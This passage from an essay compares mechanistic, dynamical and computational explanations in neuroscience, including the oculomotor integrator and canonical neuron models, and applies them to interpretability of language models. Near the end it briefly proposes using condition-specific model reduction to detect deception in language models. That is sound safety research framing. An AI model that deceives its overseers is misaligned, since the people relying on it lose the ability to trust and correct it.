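Alternation, where $\phi$ is 180 degrees, is stable only while $b/a$ is above ¼. Moving faster lowers $b/a$, and once it drops below ¼ the fingers switch. The model correctly predicts an abrupt change, but $\phi$ describes the fingers, not any part of the nervous system. Kaplan and Craver conclude that the model compactly restates the phenomenon.

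They were arguing against philosophers such as Anthony Chemero and Michael Silberstein, who had written that a dynamical model is explanatory if it accurately describes what happened and predicts what would have happened in other circumstances. The second requirement is hard to meet, because a model can predict familiar cases well without capturing the general law. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* describes a transformer that Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained on tens of millions of simulated planetary orbits. It predicted the planets' positions very accurately, but when the researchers trained it further to infer the force on each planet, the law of gravity it implied was wrong and changed with the sample of data.

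The mapping requirement excludes more or fewer models depending on how strictly one reads "correspond". Kaplan has said that it is enough for at least one variable to correspond to an identifiable part. Most population models would pass by that standard, because a weighted sum of firing rates is a property of real neurons. The equation for $\kappa$ in a low-rank network passes even on a strict reading, because all its terms come from the units' weights and activation functions. Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins have proposed a modified requirement that they think some artificial networks satisfy as models of the brain.

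Kaplan and Craver also claim that a model that passes their test explains better the more relevant detail it includes. Their critics' most effective attacks have been on this claim.

### When detail gets in the way

Ross (2015) objects in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience* that scientists sometimes want to know why very different mechanisms behave alike. In 1948 Alan Hodgkin injected current into crab neurons and found that they fell into classes. Class I neurons begin firing at a very low rate and speed up smoothly as the current grows, whereas class II neurons start abruptly at a higher rate. Researchers have since found class I neurons in many animals, including most neurons in the mammalian cortex. Class I neurons differ enormously in their ion channels. There are more than 100 kinds of potassium channel alone, and one neuron typically has over a dozen kinds of channel.

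In 1986 Bard Ermentrout and Nancy Kopell proved that a large family of neuron models reduces to a single equation near the threshold for firing. The models in this family all go from rest to firing by the same kind of transition, and class I neurons are the ones that make it. The equation is

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = (1 - \cos\theta) + (1 + \cos\theta)\,r,$$

where $\theta$ is the neuron's position in its firing cycle and $r$ is the input relative to threshold. If $r$ is negative, the neuron rests. If $r$ is positive, it fires at a rate of $\sqrt r/\pi$, which starts from zero and doubles when $r$ quadruples.

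The variable $\theta$ does not correspond to any channel or current. Adding one neuron's channels to the model would make it false of the others, so it would no longer explain what they share. Ross accepts that a mechanistic model can explain why one particular neuron is in class I. The two models explain different things, but only one of them counts as an explanation under Kaplan and Craver's requirement. A mechanist can fairly reply that the theorem applies to a neuron only if the neuron's channels produce the right kind of transition. The mechanism is then necessary for applying the explanation, but $\theta$ still doesn't map onto any part of it.

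Chirimuuta (2014), in *Minimal models and canonical neural computations*, argues that computational explanations can also be distinct from mechanistic ones by showing why a computation is worth doing. In many brain areas, for example, a neuron's response is roughly its own input divided by the pooled input of its neighbours:

$$R_i = \frac{D_i^2}{\sigma^2 + \sum_j D_j^2}.$$

With $\sigma = 1$ and inputs of 3 and 1, the two responses are 0.82 and 0.09. If the light becomes ten times stronger, the inputs become 30 and 10, but the responses rise only to 0.90 and 0.10. The neurons preserve the pattern without needing a larger range of firing rates. Different circuits may do this division by different means, with the same benefit. Efficient coding explains why division suits neurons with a limited range, but it doesn't show that a given circuit divides, or how.

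Chirimuuta later argued that all knowledge of the brain comes from simplifying it, and that neuroscience therefore faces a trade-off between intelligibility and predictive accuracy. The population vector is easy to understand but rests on false assumptions. A recurrent network decodes arm movements more accurately, but its equations, if written out, would have too many terms for a person to grasp.

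Crook and Kästner, in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, reply that Chirimuuta confuses how easy a model is to understand with how much it helps scientists understand the brain. A complicated model may teach them more once they have worked out how it operates. For example, the individual weights of the network that Mante and colleagues trained were incomprehensible, but fixed-point analysis gave neuroscientists a new idea about the prefrontal cortex. The reply depends on such an analysis succeeding, which nobody can guarantee for a larger network. Thompson, in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, adds that scientists' ability to understand a kind of model changes as they develop better tools, so a model's opacity now is a poor guide to whether it will stay opaque.

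### How the eyes hold their position

Sherringtonians and Hopfieldians can both claim the system that keeps the eyes still as a success. Barack and Krakauer list it among the Sherringtonian successes, but the standard account describes it as an attractor in a state space, which is a typically Hopfieldian idea.

After a quick eye movement, the muscles need a steady command to stop the eye from sliding back towards the centre. *The performance of mind* recounts how physiologists found two signals in the neurons that drive these muscles, one proportional to the eye's velocity and a later one proportional to its position. Theorists inferred that some network must integrate the velocity signal, adding it up over time to get position. Researchers located that network in the brainstem about two decades after theorists had inferred what it computed.

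If $E$ is the stored position and $v$ the velocity signal, the integrator follows

$$\frac{dE}{dt} = v - aE.$$

When $a$ is zero, the integrator is perfect and holds any eye position indefinitely. When $a$ is positive, the integrator leaks and the eye drifts back to the centre. When $a$ is negative, the integrator is unstable and the eye drifts outwards. Okamura, Baker and Hirata (2011) note in *Monocular eye position specificity in the oculomotor neural integrator* that experimenters can make an animal's integrator leaky or unstable by giving it misleading visual feedback.

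In 1996 Sebastian Seung argued that the existing recordings fitted a line attractor, with a fixed point for every eye position. Activity in a single neuron soon fades, so the network has to sustain it by feedback. If activity fades with time constant $\tau$ and feedback restores a fraction $w$ of it, then

$$a = \frac{1 - w}{\tau}.$$

With $\tau$ at 0.1 seconds, the drift has a time constant of 10 seconds when feedback is 0.99 and one second when it is 0.9. *Lyapunov theory demonstrating a fundamental limit on the speed of systems consolidation* addresses how the brain could learn such precise tuning, which earlier models had left open.

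The equation does not determine the circuit. Inagaki and Hirata (2015), in *Different roles for ipsilateral positive feedback and commissural inhibitory networks*, describe two candidate sources of feedback. Neurons on each side of the brainstem excite others on the same side, and the two sides inhibit each other. Call the strengths of these connections $e$ and $i$, and let eye position depend on the difference between the activity of the two sides, $x_L - x_R$. In a simple linear model,

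$$\tau\frac{d(x_L - x_R)}{dt} = -(x_L - x_R) + (e + i)(x_L - x_R) + \text{input}.$$

How well the circuit holds the eyes still depends only on the sum $e + i$. A circuit with $e = 0.9$ and $i = 0.1$ and one with $e = 0.1$ and $i = 0.9$ both hold them perfectly. But if we cut the connections between the two sides, the feedback falls to $e$, and the eyes drift with a time constant of 1 second in the first circuit and 0.11 seconds in the second.

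The views differ here because they concern different questions. The line attractor explains why both circuits can hold any position, as Ross would expect, and the difference $x_L - x_R$ gives a closed description. To predict what a lesion will do, we need to know $e$ and $i$ separately, as the mechanists would expect. Inagaki and Hirata wrote that nobody yet knew how the two kinds of connection contribute in real animals.

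Intervening on the neurons also led researchers to question the dynamical account. *Optogenetic perturbations reveal the dynamics of an oculomotor integrator* used light to disturb the integrator and compared the results with several models. In one model, activity that leaves the line returns to it nearer the centre. Since random noise keeps pushing activity off the line, the eyes drift steadily inwards. With enough noise, the network behaves more like a single fixed point than a line. Models with and without this inward pull can produce similar activity until they are disturbed, so fitting normal activity was not enough to establish the dynamics.

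The wiring and the equation don't make the activity a memory of *eye position*, because other brain areas may use similar integrators to track head direction or accumulate evidence for a decision. Shagrir (2012), in *Structural representations and the brain*, uses eye-movement research to argue that such models describe neural activity as a structural representation, one whose internal relations mirror relations in the world. On a line attractor, for example, neighbouring states stand for neighbouring eye positions.

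Frances Egan argues that the mathematical function, here integration, is the explanatory core of a computational theory, and that what the activity represents is a gloss on it. Shagrir and Bechtel, in *Marr's Computational Level and Delineating Phenomena*, think this leaves out half of Marr's top level, the question of why the system computes that function. The brain integrates eye velocity because an eye's position is the sum of its past movements, and someone who looked only inside the brainstem would miss that reason.

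### Starting from behaviour

Krakauer and colleagues (2017) argued that neuroscientists should analyse behaviour carefully before looking for its neural causes. Silencing a set of neurons may abolish a behaviour, but the result is hard to interpret without knowing what the behaviour consists of. One of their examples is slow movement in Parkinson's disease. In an experiment, patients could move both quickly and accurately, though they needed more attempts to produce enough fast movements. Their slowness therefore looked more like a reluctance to spend effort than an inability, and a researcher would look for the causes of each in different circuits.

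The eye integrator supports this argument, since researchers inferred the computation from the signals needed to hold the eye. But the definition of the behaviour can change as research proceeds. Okamura and colleagues cite a study of goldfish in which 59% of integrator neurons followed both eyes together, 37% followed the eye on their own side and 4% followed the opposite eye. Inagaki and Hirata report that experimenters can alter how well an eye holds its position in one half of its range without affecting the other half. "Holding the eyes still" may therefore be several tasks. Shagrir and Bechtel point out that scientists often redefine a phenomenon while looking for its mechanism, so they cannot always define the behaviour before they begin looking.

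An artificial network's pattern of errors can reveal a lot about the algorithm it uses, while a good score on a task reveals little. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, recommend looking for unusual cases, patterns of breakdown and other behavioural signatures of particular algorithms. Such signatures distinguished the two adders from each other, and the Clock algorithm from the Pizza algorithm.

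### Is there one right way to take a network apart?

Williams and colleagues think that mechanistic interpretability seeks mechanisms in the philosophers' sense, meaning parts and activities organised to produce a phenomenon. They deny that a network has one true set of parts. In biology, organs, cells and molecules can all be parts of mechanisms, and no level is more real than the others. The best level depends on whether the goal is to control a model's outputs, understand how it generalises or detect deception. This position, called explanatory pluralism, fits the proposals by He, Achterberg and colleagues to analyse a language model at all of Marr's levels. It also fits work on causal abstraction, which matches the variables of a simple algorithm to parts of a network, as Méloux and colleagues did with XOR.

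In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi define explanation more narrowly. An explanation in this field must be about the model itself, refer to real things inside it, trace causes step by step and be open to refutation. They call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its steps also match the network's. A description of the wrong adder would be only behaviourally faithful.

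A full trace of the network's steps is faithful in both senses, so Ayonrinde and Jaburi also want explanations to compress what they describe into a form people can understand. This brings them closer to the pluralists, because how much detail to drop depends partly on who needs the explanation and why.

The two positions still differ on rival explanations at the same level. Williams and colleagues would judge a way of dividing up a network by whether it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, and not by how well it matches the network's real structure. But an intervention through a dormant pathway can also control a network, so pluralists need some way to exclude such cases. Someone can accept transistors, gates and registers as equally good parts of a chip without accepting two incompatible accounts of how the chip carries digits in addition.

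Williams and colleagues also point out that interpretability researchers use "feature" for two things, which philosophers call the vehicle and the content of a representation. For the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, the vehicle is a direction in the model's activity and the content is the bridge. Researchers can be right about one and wrong about the other. They might find a direction that the model uses but give it the wrong label, or correctly conclude that the model represents a concept but look for it in single units when it lies along a direction.

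Lena Kästner and Barnaby Crook (2024) apply the philosophy of mechanisms to interpretability. Life scientists always use more than one technique to discover a mechanism. According to Williams and colleagues, Kästner and Crook want interpretability researchers to do the same, coordinating different experiments and revising their theories as the results come in.

### Reducing a model under one condition

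Arco Bast and a colleague at the Max Planck Institute for Neurobiology of Behavior tried to get a simple explanation out of a very detailed one. They began with simulations of neurons in the rat's cortex, each with thousands of synapses and many kinds of ion channel. Instead of trying to explain everything such a neuron can do, they chose one condition, in which something touches a whisker of an anaesthetised rat. They then proceeded as follows:

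1. Simulate the detailed neuron under this condition and record which synapses are active and when the neuron spikes.
2. Group the synapses by whether they excite or inhibit, by distance from the cell body in steps of 50 micrometres, and by how long ago they were active in steps of a millisecond.
3. Find the weight for each group that best predicts the spikes.
4. Replace the weights with smooth curves, and add a penalty for having just fired.

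The reduced model has the form

$$P(\text{spike}) = g\left(\sum_s f(d_s)\,k(t_s) - h\right),$$

where the sum runs over active synapses, $d_s$ is a synapse's distance from the cell body and $t_s$ is the time since it was active. The curves $f$ and $k$ give the weights for distance and time, with inhibitory synapses counting negatively, $h$ is the penalty and $g$ turns the total into a probability. The model predicted the detailed neuron's spikes with 97% accuracy. Synapses more than about 500 micrometres away hardly mattered.

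The same form worked for seven simulated neurons with very different shapes and channels. As in Ross's example, one simple description covers many mechanisms. The mechanism still explains some of the differences, since the curves changed with dendrite thickness.

Bast's colleague suggested using the method on language models, for example by fitting a reduced model to situations where deception would be useful, but had not tried it. The stomach circuit gives a reason for caution, because pairs of neurons that burst alike at one temperature behaved differently when the experimenters warmed them, and a model fitted only to the first temperature could not have predicted this. The reduced neuron model has the same limit, since it needs further features for active whisking. Anyone who used the method for safety would have to know which conditions matter and be able to create them.

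### What would count as success

Each position implies a different test of whether researchers have explained a system.

| Position | Success for the eye integrator | Success for a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Sherringtonian or mechanist | Measured connections predict how fast the eyes drift after each lesion | Identified parts and connections predict the effect of each intervention |
| Hopfieldian | A few variables predict where activity goes after any disturbance | States and the transformations between them predict behaviour, whichever units carry them |
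| Ross's shared behaviour | A proof that different circuits reduce to the same equation | A reason why networks with different weights behave alike |
| Efficient coding | A reason why this way of storing position is worth its cost | A reason why training favours one representation over another |
| Behaviour first | Patterns of drift and adaptation rule out rival accounts of the task | Errors on chosen inputs rule out rival algorithms |
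| Condition-specific reduction | A small model predicts new trials under one stated condition | A small model predicts answers to new prompts of one stated kind |

A single study can pass several of these tests. Gurnee and colleagues' account of how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines covers the model's states, the parts that transform them and the advantage of a curved representation, and interventions support the account. But the study examined one narrow task, so it does not show that the model's other abilities can be explained at all these levels.
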